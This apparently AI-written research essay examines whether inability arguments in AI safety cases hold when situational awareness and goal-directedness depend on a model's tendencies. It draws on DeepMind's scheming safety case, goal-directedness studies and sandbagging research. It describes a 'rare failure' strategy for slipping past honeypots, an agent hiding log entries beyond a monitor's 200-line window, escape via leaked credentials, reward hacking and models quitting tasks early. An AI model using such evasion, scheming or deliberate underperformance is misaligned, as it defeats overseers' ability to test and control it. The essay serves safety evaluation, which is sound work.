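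The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend). Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from the conversations. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Rates also changed during a single deployment, often by more than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to its system prompts complicate that comparison.

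This is more encouraging for chat, where a company has over a million suitable conversations to draw on, than for the sandbox. If a difference in how tools respond can change the rate of a mundane misbehavior twentyfold, then 50 runs in an artificial sandbox are weak evidence about a tendency that may depend on how long a task lasts, what blocks it, and what the model has read during it.

### Is a tendency that nobody has seen safe enough?

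The sampling bound suggests a reply to the whole objection. If the model has never shown M in a very large number of realistic trials, M is rare, and the developer does not need to know whether the model lacks the ability or the tendency.

This is a good reply for many harms. A developer who can tolerate one failure in a thousand runs needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, provided they resemble real use. But the reply changes the argument into a claim about what the model will do, namely how often it does something in given conditions. The argument then no longer covers a model whose motives differ from those of the tested model.

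The number of test runs needed also becomes impractical as the harm grows. To be 95% confident that the chance of any escape in 100,000 deployment runs is at most 5%, the developer needs about 5.8 million clean test runs, 58 times as many as the deployment itself. The reviewers of DeepMind's case note that safety engineers typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of about one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. If that is a rate per run, the developer would need three billion clean runs. No known method can demonstrate such a low failure probability through black-box testing alone (testing that looks only at inputs and outputs), even for conventional systems.

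A scheming model could exploit this arithmetic. Balesni and colleagues describe a "rare failure" strategy, in which a model takes only one in 10,000 of the opportunities to misbehave that it considers real and worthwhile. Such a model has about a 90% chance of passing every one of 1,000 honeypots, which are staged opportunities, even if it recognises none of them as tests. Over 100,000 comparable opportunities in deployment, it would misbehave about ten times.

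Even an unusually large test can miss something the model is able to do. Williams and colleagues tried to detect any new kind of misaligned behavior occurring in at least 0.003% of ChatGPT replies. A behavior just below that threshold could still happen almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by estimating the probability that it produces the behavior, for example by sampling many answers, rather than recording only whether it did. They then extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities to a larger number of queries. A query that didn't produce the behavior in one attempt may still have a 0.5% chance of doing so, which a simple count would miss. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

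Jones and colleagues also tried the method on tendencies. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, each telling it to act as an assistant in some field, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The questions were synthetic, and a model's multiple-choice answers might not match its behavior in an open-ended task. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and say that they did not study shifts between the two. So the method helps when the deployment is much larger than the test, but it offers no protection if the tendency becomes active in circumstances the test didn't include.

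### Why this is not sandbagging

Safety case authors such as Dassanayake and colleagues already ask evaluators to rule out sandbagging. Mixed prerequisites pose a different problem, which the remedies for sandbagging may not solve.

Sandbagging hides an ability the model has, so the score is too low. A better test, such as one run after fine-tuning, would correct this measurement error.

An accurate measurement of a tendency can mislead if the tendency varies with circumstances. Suppose the sandboxed model's test tasks each take 20 minutes and present no obstacles, so it never looks for a way around its restrictions. In deployment, it works on a task for a week, and a faulty permission setting stops it halfway. It then looks for a way around the restrictions, finds a flaw and uses it. The evaluators' rate of 0 in 50 was accurate for short tasks without obstacles. The model concealed nothing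 and was doing its best at the test tasks, so even a perfect sandbagging detector would have found nothing.

The two problems can occur together. A model that recognises a test might both underperform on the tasks evaluators set and refrain from things it would do elsewhere. But ruling out sandbagging shows only that the model tried to do what the evaluators asked. If they never asked it to escape, the result does not show whether it could.

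### When the argument survives

The inability argument works for a mixed prerequisite if evaluators show that the model lacks the ability A in conditions where the tendency T was active. Step 3 of the derivation left two possibilities, a missing ability or an inactive tendency, and showing that T was active rules out the second. Since M needs A, M will then be absent in every context, however much the model's inclinations change. A developer with this evidence is entitled to say that the model is unable "even if it was misaligned".

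For the sandbox, this means telling the model to escape and pushing it to try as hard as it can. Balesni and colleagues include a similar test in an imaginary safety case for an agent that prepares training data inside an AI company. The evaluators simulate the deployment and instruct the agent to divert payments by changing cryptocurrency wallet addresses in the data. It succeeds about half the time, so the developer cannot claim that it is unable to cause harm. The same agent chooses safe and honest actions in 99.9% of 1,000 honeypots, where nobody tells it to misbehave. The two tests cover different situations, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but a developer who had run only the honeypots might have wrongly concluded that the agent was unable to cause harm. Balesni and colleagues rightly use the honeypot result only to support an argument about alignment.

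*SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, separately measures how often agents scheme voluntarily and how well they scheme when given guidance. Only the guided results can support a claim about ability. Guidance may give a model part of the ability as well as the motive, so a guided success can make the model look more able than it is. For an inability argument, this error is on the safe side. Failure with guidance is better evidence of inability than failure without it.

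The developer also has to show that A will stay missing. The reviewers of DeepMind's case point out that the deployment environment may give a model information or access that the safety case assumes it would have to obtain for itself, for instance through leaked credentials or overly broad tool access. Showing that the model cannot work out the sandbox's layout is of little use if someone includes the layout in its instructions.

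Occasionally a developer can show that a model lacks an ability without running any test, which avoids the question of whether the tendency was active. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It is clear from its architecture and training data that it cannot process audio, whatever its tendencies. They add that this kind of reasoning gets harder as systems become more autonomous, because they may acquire tools that their developers never meant to give them.

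## Is situational awareness an ability?

The architecture of GPT-2 rules out hearing, but nothing in the architecture of a modern language model rules out situational awareness, meaning the model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, and its use of that knowledge. Developers have to test for it, and what a test can show depends on what situational awareness consists of. In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind divided it into three components:

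- knowing facts about language models and the settings in which people deploy them
- using those facts toward an objective
- seeking new information

Only the knowledge behaves like a pure ability.

### Knowing, using and seeking

Evaluators can ask a model what a system prompt is, or whether companies usually log what their AI agents do. As with arithmetic, asking doesn't change what they are measuring, and they can make the questions harder by choosing more obscure facts. A model that still answers wrongly after good elicitation probably lacks the knowledge.

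Early research on situational awareness was mostly about measurement. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* puts a 2023 paper and the Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024 in this group. The results indicated that situational awareness is real and measurable and seems to increase with model size, as an ability would. Neither paper identified a level at which it becomes dangerous. A test of knowledge alone probably couldn't, because a model may know something without using it, just as someone may know that her office records its phone calls and not think of it during a call.

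A model needs both ability and inclination to use facts about its situation. Suppose a coding agent has read that its company's monitoring software checks only the first 200 lines of each log. Working out that an entry on line 201 would escape notice takes some skill, which evaluators can test by telling the agent to hide an entry. Whether the agent would draw that conclusion and act on it during an ordinary task depends on whether it has an objective that hiding would serve and how inclined it is to pursue the objective that way.

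Seeking new information is almost entirely a tendency. It takes some skill, since an agent has to know where to look and understand what it finds. But an agent that routinely opens files for its job can also open the file that describes its own restrictions. Agents vary in whether they do so when the task doesn't call for it, and evaluators can't find that out by telling them to look.

Some testers already treat situational awareness as something a prompt can encourage. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, researchers ran Gemini 3 models under several prompting conditions, some with "agency" prompts that encouraged situational awareness. Such a prompt would do little for a pure ability like arithmetic.

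A defender of the inability argument could reply that scheming requires knowledge, so a model without that knowledge could not scheme, however inclined it was to seek or use it. This reasoning is valid, but it is doubtful that current models lack the knowledge. The reviewers of DeepMind's case point out that a model may bring general knowledge of AI systems, evaluations and organisations from its training. At the start of a deployment it lacks specific knowledge, such as which company it works for, what the monitors check and which permissions it has. It can get those facts by being told them or by looking for them, so lacking them is not a fixed limit on what it can do.

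### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind thought that sabotaging the company's code, research or decisions would require both a top human's stealth and basic situational awareness. It offered Gemini's results on five stealth tasks and eleven awareness tasks as evidence that the model lacked at least one of the two.

The harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, so a model that lacks either can't cause it. How much safety margin this gives depends on whether the tests for the two go wrong independently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the stealth tests wrongly clear the model and a 20% chance that the awareness tests do. If the two mistakes are independent, the chance of both is 4%. If a single cause such as weak elicitation would produce both, the chance is 20%, and the second set of tests adds nothing.

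The reviewers would have preferred DeepMind to show that both stealth and situational awareness were missing, because they doubt that a model needs both to cause harm. Someone might tell a stealthy model the facts it needs. A model with awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight, or might not need to hide if people supported what it was doing.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers a later model tested on the same suite, describes an awareness task called Max Tokens. The agent's configuration severely limits how much text it can output at a time, and its task requires more. To succeed, the agent has to notice the limit, infer that a setting imposes it, find the setting and change it.

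An agent can fail at any of these steps. It may not know what an output limit is, or it may know and never look for one. It may also find the setting and leave it alone because nobody gave it permission to change its own configuration. Most companies would want this, yet the agent gets the same score as one that had no idea what was wrong.

In the stealth tasks, by contrast, evaluators give the model a devious objective and tell it to avoid suspicion. In Strategic Rule Breaking, for example, the agent handles customer support tickets. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but it loses points if an occasional check catches it, so the best strategy is to work out how the checks operate and exploit them. Because the evaluators supply the motive, failure on these tasks is better evidence that the model lacks the ability.

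### What the reviewers found

Six people reviewed the case, supervised by Stephen Barrett of the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. It aims for confidence that no credible remaining doubt could overturn. Each member first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to keep the group from settling too early on a shared view. They then checked the logic step by step, traced routes to severe harm, graded the evidence and wrote "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not established its conclusion. The counter-cases are not arguments that Gemini will cause harm.

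The reviewers used a five-step scale, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, to grade how strongly the test results supported each claim. No claim received the top grade.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |
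| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |

The awareness argument is weaker at the link between the tasks and situational awareness. The reviewers say this is because the suite covers too little. In nine of the eleven tasks, the model has to realise that it can't finish unless it changes a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. If Gemini were generally reluctant to change its own settings, that tendency alone could explain nine failures.

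The suite mostly tests one narrow way of using facts. DeepMind did not argue that the suite covers all three components of situational awareness or define how much awareness counts as "basic". A model might also fail because it gives up too soon, uses tools badly or solves local problems poorly. A model that cannot edit a file poses little threat, but developers are working hard to remove these weaknesses, and a safety case that relied on them would be relying on a different inability from the one it names.

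Even a broader suite of the same kind would record only the model's actions, so it could not distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it but doesn't act on it. The reviewers add that DeepMind did not use interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, or elicitation techniques, which try to bring out hidden abilities, and that either might have helped distinguish the two. When they first read the case, the reviewers also noted that it covered the ability to scheme but not the tendency, a point they later said they might have developed with more time.

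DeepMind could in principle rely on stealth alone, since its argument only requires that models lack either stealth or situational awareness. The reviewers think the case would still fail. Only two of the five stealth tasks, covering one's tracks and evading a classifier, meaningfully supported the inability claim. In another, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, although the reviewers think that task tests persuasion more than stealth.

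They also question whether severe harm requires stealth as good as a top human's. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had been hiding anything. The example shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls. It is weaker evidence about a scheming model, which would have to get a deliberately harmful change past people who might be looking for one.

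The claim that awareness is necessary also has little support. DeepMind cited expert consensus, but the reviewers found only two sources on it. One supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness but doesn't specify how much. The other also discusses failures that require none, such as reward hacking. The reviewers conclude that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but that nobody has shown at what level it becomes dangerous.

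### Knowledge that the deployment supplies

An inability claim about awareness has to limit everything the model knows while it is in use:

knowledge in use = knowledge from training + knowledge supplied + knowledge found by looking

The supplied part can come from system prompts, retrieved documents, tool outputs, or notes from earlier sessions. The awareness tests mostly ran within a single session, so they could not show how this part grows over time.

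To see what the tests left out, the reviewers modeled a deployed system as eleven components, including the software that assembles prompts, the memory store, the gateway to tools, the safety monitors and the people who assign and review the work. In their analysis, DeepMind's tests examined only one of these, the language model itself.

Suppose a company uses an agent with a memory to maintain its internal software. The system prompt names the company and the team. A blocked command returns an error message that explains the permission rule. A week later, someone asks the agent to fix a bug in the logging system, and the software retrieves the documentation it needs. Without seeking any of this information, the agent now has notes that describe much of its own supervision. The reviewers consider this kind of gradual build-up a realistic first stage of an attack, partly because no single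 step reveals enough to alert a monitor.

Employees can also supply the knowledge by mistake. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox but gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent collects credentials and sets up a foothold outside the company. The reviewers judge that this requires hacking skill and long-range planning, while situational awareness and stealth would help but are not necessary. An accurate finding that the model lacks situational awareness would therefore not rule out the scenario. The reviewers rate the scenario as moderately plausible unless the company adds further safeguards.

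The problem grows when someone else relies on the developer's claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* gives the example of a fictional robotics company that wants a frontier coding agent to write its product code and uses DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made part of its own. DeepMind's tests don't cover that company's prompts, memory and tools.

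Developers also have commercial reasons to make models more aware, because an agent that understands its working environment is more useful. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind either test the whole agent, including awareness that builds up through prompts and memory over several sessions, or limit the claim to the model it tested.

### DeepMind's own doubts

DeepMind had already identified several of these problems as defeaters. It acknowledged that the tasks might be too hard or too specific, in which case failing them would show little about real deployments. Models might also fail because of poor elicitation, because they were sandbagging or because they recognized the test, and better supporting software might later bring out more ability. The human baselines were few and noisy. DeepMind also noted that companies might supervise AI agents less closely than employees, which would weaken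 its comparison of the two.

It nevertheless judged that the case would hold in the near term, and limited it to Gemini's immediate successors within four months. This is a more modest claim than that a type of system is safe. The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing the argument and tests and being unusually open about possible defeaters, but they criticize it for neither estimating the remaining risks nor explaining why they were acceptable. Naming a defeater does not answer it, and under Assurance 2.0 a finished case should have no unanswered defeaters.

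The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified its top-level claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. DeepMind may therefore have known some of the information they found missing, such as the description of the deployment, without publishing it. The reviewers also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. They say the shortcomings reflect the state of the field.

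These allowances don't affect the objection that the awareness tests record only actions, because the objection follows from the published design. DeepMind's own defeaters don't fully cover it either. A model that tries its best at Max Tokens may still leave its configuration alone, and neither poor elicitation nor sandbagging would be the cause.

### Gemini 3 and after

DeepMind ran the suite again on an early version of Gemini 3 Pro and published the results in November 2025. The model solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. DeepMind concluded that it had not reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. At that level, a model has enough awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. DeepMind described this approach to misalignment as exploratory and did not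 tie the level to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, while Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. On the stealth and awareness suite, it did about as well as its predecessors and in many cases scored lower, though it improved noticeably on two awareness tasks. Greater ability should not lower a score on a test of ability, so the lower scores could reflect a change in what the model is inclined to do, although noise or the narrowness of the tasks might also explain them.

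Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 looked similar on the awareness suite, but *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports a notable increase in scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an auditor was trying to provoke them.

DeepMind still made the inability claim for Gemini 3 Pro and used it to answer evidence about a tendency. Outside testers had found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter such behavior, but judged it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

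An inability argument works only if what the model lacks is really an ability. The stealth results give some support to DeepMind's conclusion, because the evaluators had told the model to be stealthy. The awareness results give much less, because a low score may come from the model's inclinations, which could change in the same circumstances that lead it to deceive.

Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* in February 2026. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, DeepMind reported unspecified gains over Gemini 3 Pro in the areas of AI research and misalignment, but considered the model too inconsistent to reach the relevant capability levels. Inconsistency is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. In its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 3 Pro, DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 10 to 200 attempts,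 which is a sensible rule for testing an ability. A model that sometimes works out its situation has shown that it can, and how often it does so depends partly on its skill and partly on whether it tries.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* replaced Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 with a Stealth and Situational Awareness level that has almost the same definition. The framework defines situational awareness as the "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting". Discovering and using are the two components that depend on what a model is inclined to do, but the definition treats both as abilities.

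The framework considers a model's tendencies only once the model has reached this level. DeepMind may then accept the risk because its safeguards are adequate or because the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. The framework treats a model that reaches none of its levels as acceptable because it should lack the necessary capabilities. If a model's awareness depends on circumstances that the tests don't reproduce, it can stay below the level, and DeepMind can deploy it without having to show anything about its tendencies.

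## Is goal-directedness an ability?

Inability arguments can also rest on goal-directedness, which is how far a model uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal. A developer might argue that a model could not carry out a long scheme because it loses its way or gives up on every long task in testing. This follows only if the model was using all of its abilities, and researchers who have checked find that models often don't.

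### Measuring unused ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Under this definition it is a tendency, and abilities are only what a model may or may not use. Earlier researchers often equated goal-directedness with task success, which, as Everitt and colleagues point out, arguably reveals more about ability.

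Their measure sets the model's actual performance between two reference points:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (full-ability return − random return)

The return is the average score on a task over many attempts. The random return is what an agent would get by choosing its actions at random, and the full-ability return is what the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A goal-directedness (GD) of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and a GD of 0 means it did no better than chance.

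Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. It can measure the blocks, but each measurement is slightly off. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. Judging by how accurately the model measures when measuring is its only task, it should manage 17.4 cm. It actually builds towers of 16.2 cm.

GD = (16.2 − 15.0) / (17.4 − 15.0) = 1.2 / 2.4 = 0.5

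The model achieved half of the improvement over chance that its abilities allowed. Another model might measure so badly that the tallest tower it could build is 16.2 cm. If it also builds 16.2 cm towers, its GD is 1. An evaluator who saw only the towers could not tell the two models apart, although the first would build taller ones if it tried harder.

GD can also be below 0 or above 1. A negative score means the model did worse than chance. A score above 1 means the evaluators underestimated the model's abilities, since it can't use more ability than it has.

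### The block experiments

Everitt and colleagues gave models four tasks in a simulated world of blocks. They chose tasks that break down into smaller ones so they could test each necessary ability separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower, using noisy measurements | Estimating a block's height |
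| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and also build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The above, and building a specified pair of towers |
| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights | All of the above |

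To find the full-ability return for the two-block tower, the researchers asked each model to estimate the height of a single block many times and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder with the same errors. The simulation adds one of the recorded errors to each block's true height, picks the two blocks that now look tallest, and records their true combined height. The full-ability return is the average over 10,000 simulated towers.

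They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using three, four and five blocks and 30 runs with different random starting conditions for each task and subtask. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they still seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, although the gap was too small to be certain.

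The models often fell short because they measured too little. Each took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The typical error of one measurement is 10% of the block's height, or about 0.75 cm for an average block. Averaging nine measurements reduces that to 0.25 cm, and the instructions did not limit the number of measurements. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without remeasuring.

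The length of the text might also have explained the drop, since models tend to do worse as the text they are working with gets longer. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length was not the main cause. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did badly in long conversations in some conditions.

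Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on Information Gathering when its system prompt told it to "really go for it", and worse when the prompt told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouraging prompt, it performed well below its estimated full ability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model, though all the tests took place in one simple world of blocks.

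The models all date from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but these were hard to test systematically because they often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

### Newer models and longer tasks

More recent studies have not repeated this measurement, but they have found that current models leave work unfinished when they have the means to continue. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 1,050 business tasks in areas such as finance, logistics and manufacturing. The shortest tasks needed about 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of interaction with tools, and the longest about a million. Each model was allowed somewhat more tool calls than a reference solution needed.

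On average, the models completed 90.4% of the goals within the shortest tasks and 46.8% within the longest. Many stopped long before they ran out of allowance. On the longest tasks, 54.0% of the submitted final answers that failed left more than three quarters of the goals undone and over half of the allowance unused, compared with 2.4% on the shortest tasks. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol had to produce 81 pages of documentation. It completed 11 of them with 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls and submitted its work as final. When the software asked it to confirm, it submitted again.

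Liu and colleagues also tracked what happened after a piece of work failed a check. On the longest tasks, the models got about 73% of these pieces to pass within seven more checks and failed all seven on only about 2%. The other 25% never reached a seventh check, because the model moved on or the run ended. The model had therefore stopped trying to repair most of the unrepaired work, so these failures do not show that it couldn't have repaired it.

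Longer tasks also require more coordination between their parts, so some of the decline is probably due to a lack of ability. Liu and colleagues did not estimate how well each model would have done if it had fully used its abilities, so we cannot tell how much of the decline comes from each cause.

*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such an estimate. The study used 15 models' scores on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities to predict how well each model would plan, choose actions, recover from errors and decide when to stop while handling banking requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.8 out of 100, below its predicted 68.5, while Claude Fable 5 scored 70.7, above its predicted 62.7. The ranking of models by the gap between actual and predicted scores was similar across separate groups of tasks. The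 benchmarks were least useful for predicting how well models recover from errors and decide when to stop.

This kind of gap is weaker evidence of unused ability than Everitt and colleagues' ratio, because it may come from an ability the benchmarks didn't measure. The predictions explained only about 37% of the variation in overall performance between models, and the study covered only banking.

### Looking inside the model

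Behavior can also mislead in the other direction. A model may pursue a goal fully and still go the wrong way because it is mistaken about where things are. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate goal pursuit from such mistaken beliefs by combining behavioral tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text.

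They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. The model could see the whole grid. They varied:

- the size of the grid, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares
- the density of walls, from an open space to a maze
- the orientation, by rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid or by swapping the start and the goal, none of which changes the difficulty
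- the goals, by adding keys and locked doors

The model chose worse moves on larger grids and among denser walls, but changes in orientation made no significant difference. It behaved as if it was heading for the goal and had more trouble when the route was harder.

The model succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door on its way. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. They suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

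Next they trained a probe on the model's activations to decode where the model took itself, the goal and the walls to be. The decoded map was right for about 70% of squares. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been right on the decoded map. Someone who judged only the moves would have attributed these errors to poor navigation or a lack of interest in the goal, but the model may have been heading for where it took the goal to be.

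There are reasons to treat that figure with caution. On an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so a wrong map would fit some wrong moves by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true grid better than they fitted the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe locating things imprecisely, and the fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal. But allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to count as correct. When they altered the activations, the model changed its moves only if they altered every layer at once, so they haven't established that the map guides the moves.

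### Higher scores without new skills

Rearranging the formula shows how much difference unused ability can make to an inability argument:

full-ability return = random return + (actual return − random return) / GD

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete a long sabotage exercise half the time. In testing, the model succeeds 30% of the time, and an agent acting at random never succeeds. If the model's GD on this kind of task is 0.5, it is using half its ability and would succeed 60% of the time if it used all of it. That is above the developer's threshold, so the 30% result would be evidence that the model has the dangerous ability.

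Measuring goal-directedness can also support an inability argument. A model that succeeded 5% of the time with a GD of 0.5 would reach only 10% if it fully used its capabilities, well below the threshold. The argument requires a GD measured on similar tasks, because a figure from stacking blocks may not carry over to sabotage.

A model that uses half its ability in tests may later use more of it without having learned a new skill. In the block experiments, one sentence in the prompt changed the results. The software around the model matters too. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) kept an agent's planning settings, prompt and tools the same and changed only the rule for deciding when it had finished. The agent stopped too early in 40 of 66 runs that began from an incomplete task under the ordinary rule, but never did so under a rule that required evidence of completion. When Liu and colleagues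 had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat 50 of their finance tasks in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, the outcomes differed substantially.

Training in one area can change how a model works in another. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) attributes the improvement to how the model pursues goals in general, including whether it keeps to the main goal when it meets an obstacle and whether it checks its work. Everitt and colleagues expect developers to have plenty of incentives to train models to be more goal-directed. A developer who does so to improve a model's office work may also make it better at any long harmful plan for which it already has the skills.

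A model's effort may also depend on the stakes. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models that rated a task as more motivating tended to put in more effort and perform better. The paper hypothesizes that some apparent limits of current models may reflect too little effort. A safety case written for routine tasks may not hold when a model faces a task it treats as important.

Some failures in long tasks, however, come from a lack of skill rather than a lack of effort. The study of office work treats keeping track of a goal and forming a correct picture of the situation as capabilities. A model that has lost track of its goal won't recover it by trying harder. Goal-directedness is therefore a mixed prerequisite, partly an ability and partly a tendency. A developer can still argue from inability by showing that the model failed because it lacked these skills.

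### Did the model try on the subtasks?

Everitt and colleagues infer a model's abilities from its performance on the subtasks. If the model also makes too little effort on the subtasks, this method underestimates its abilities. Because that estimate is in the denominator of the formula, the formula then overestimates the model's goal-directedness.

In the tower example, suppose the model could manage 17.4 cm but also measures carelessly in the subtask, so the evaluators estimate its full ability at 16.6 cm. They would calculate a GD of 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75 instead of 0.5. If the model were exactly as careless in the subtask as in the main task, they would estimate its full ability at 16.2 cm and its GD at 1. They would wrongly conclude that the model was doing its best and lacked the ability to do better.

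This error favors the developer's argument. In the sabotage example, a GD of 0.75 would give an estimated full-ability success rate of 40%, below the 50% threshold, although the true rate is 60%.

The experiments give some reason to suspect this error. Everitt and colleagues use the height-estimation subtask to measure ability, but they also use the number of measurements a model takes in it as an alternative measure of goal-directedness. The subtask resembles a psychological test of motivation in which each further step brings a smaller benefit and the person can stop at any time. In a sample run, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block three times, averaged the results and submitted its answer, although it could have kept measuring. Models that took fewer measurements also tended to have lower GD scores on the main tasks. If taking few measurements means low effort, the method underestimates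 ability most for the least goal-directed models.

Everitt and colleagues assume that a small subtask requires less goal-directedness than a long task. They argue that if this were false, the models would have shown no shortfall, or the length of the text would have explained the shortfall. This is good evidence that the models made more effort on the subtasks than on the main tasks, but it doesn't show that they made a full effort on the subtasks, which an inability argument requires.

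The opposite error is also possible. A model might do well on every subtask but fail the main task because it doesn't see how to combine the subtasks, which would be a lack of planning ability. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the four tasks all of them needed a nudge to realise that their first idea might not be the best.

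Turning up a model's effort setting doesn't reliably reveal its full ability either. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that each of the eight models tested on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, failed at the highest setting on at least one task it had solved at the lowest. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Other ways of getting a model to use its abilities, such as giving it a strong goal in the prompt, also have problems.

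### Assigned goals and a model's own goals

All of these tests give the model a goal and measure how well it pursues it. Scheming concerns goals that the developer did not intend, which a model might acquire in training. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, not how well it pursues any goals it has from training.

Their formula can't simply be applied to a model's own goals, because evaluators have to know the goal to calculate the return. They can score towers because they asked for tall ones. If a model has picked up an unintended goal, nobody knows what to score.

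A low score for an assigned goal may even be a sign that the model is pursuing another one. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring blocks many times. A model that stops after one measurement may be fully pursuing brevity. Similarly, an agent that does its assigned work half-heartedly might work thoroughly toward a goal it pursues more strongly, so its poor results on the assigned work don't prove that it can't carry out a long plan.

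Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to measure goal-directedness without naming the goal. They consider it a key prerequisite for an AI system to pursue unintended goals, including by deceiving its developers to protect them. Their measure is a ratio:

G = P(behavior | method that favors goals) / P(behavior | method that favors goals less)

For example, evaluators might generate some policies (rules for choosing actions) by optimising for randomly chosen rewards and others entirely at random. If a policy is much more likely to have come from the first method, it counts as goal-directed, whatever its goal. Xu and Rivera applied a looser version to Meta's Llama 2. They trained copies of the model with feedback on either a few tokens or all of them, to mimic rare or frequent rewards. A classifier could tell from a copy's activations which kind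 of training it had received, even on a different set of problems. This falls well short of detecting that a model has a goal, because it assumes that training with feedback on only a few tokens produces goal-directedness.

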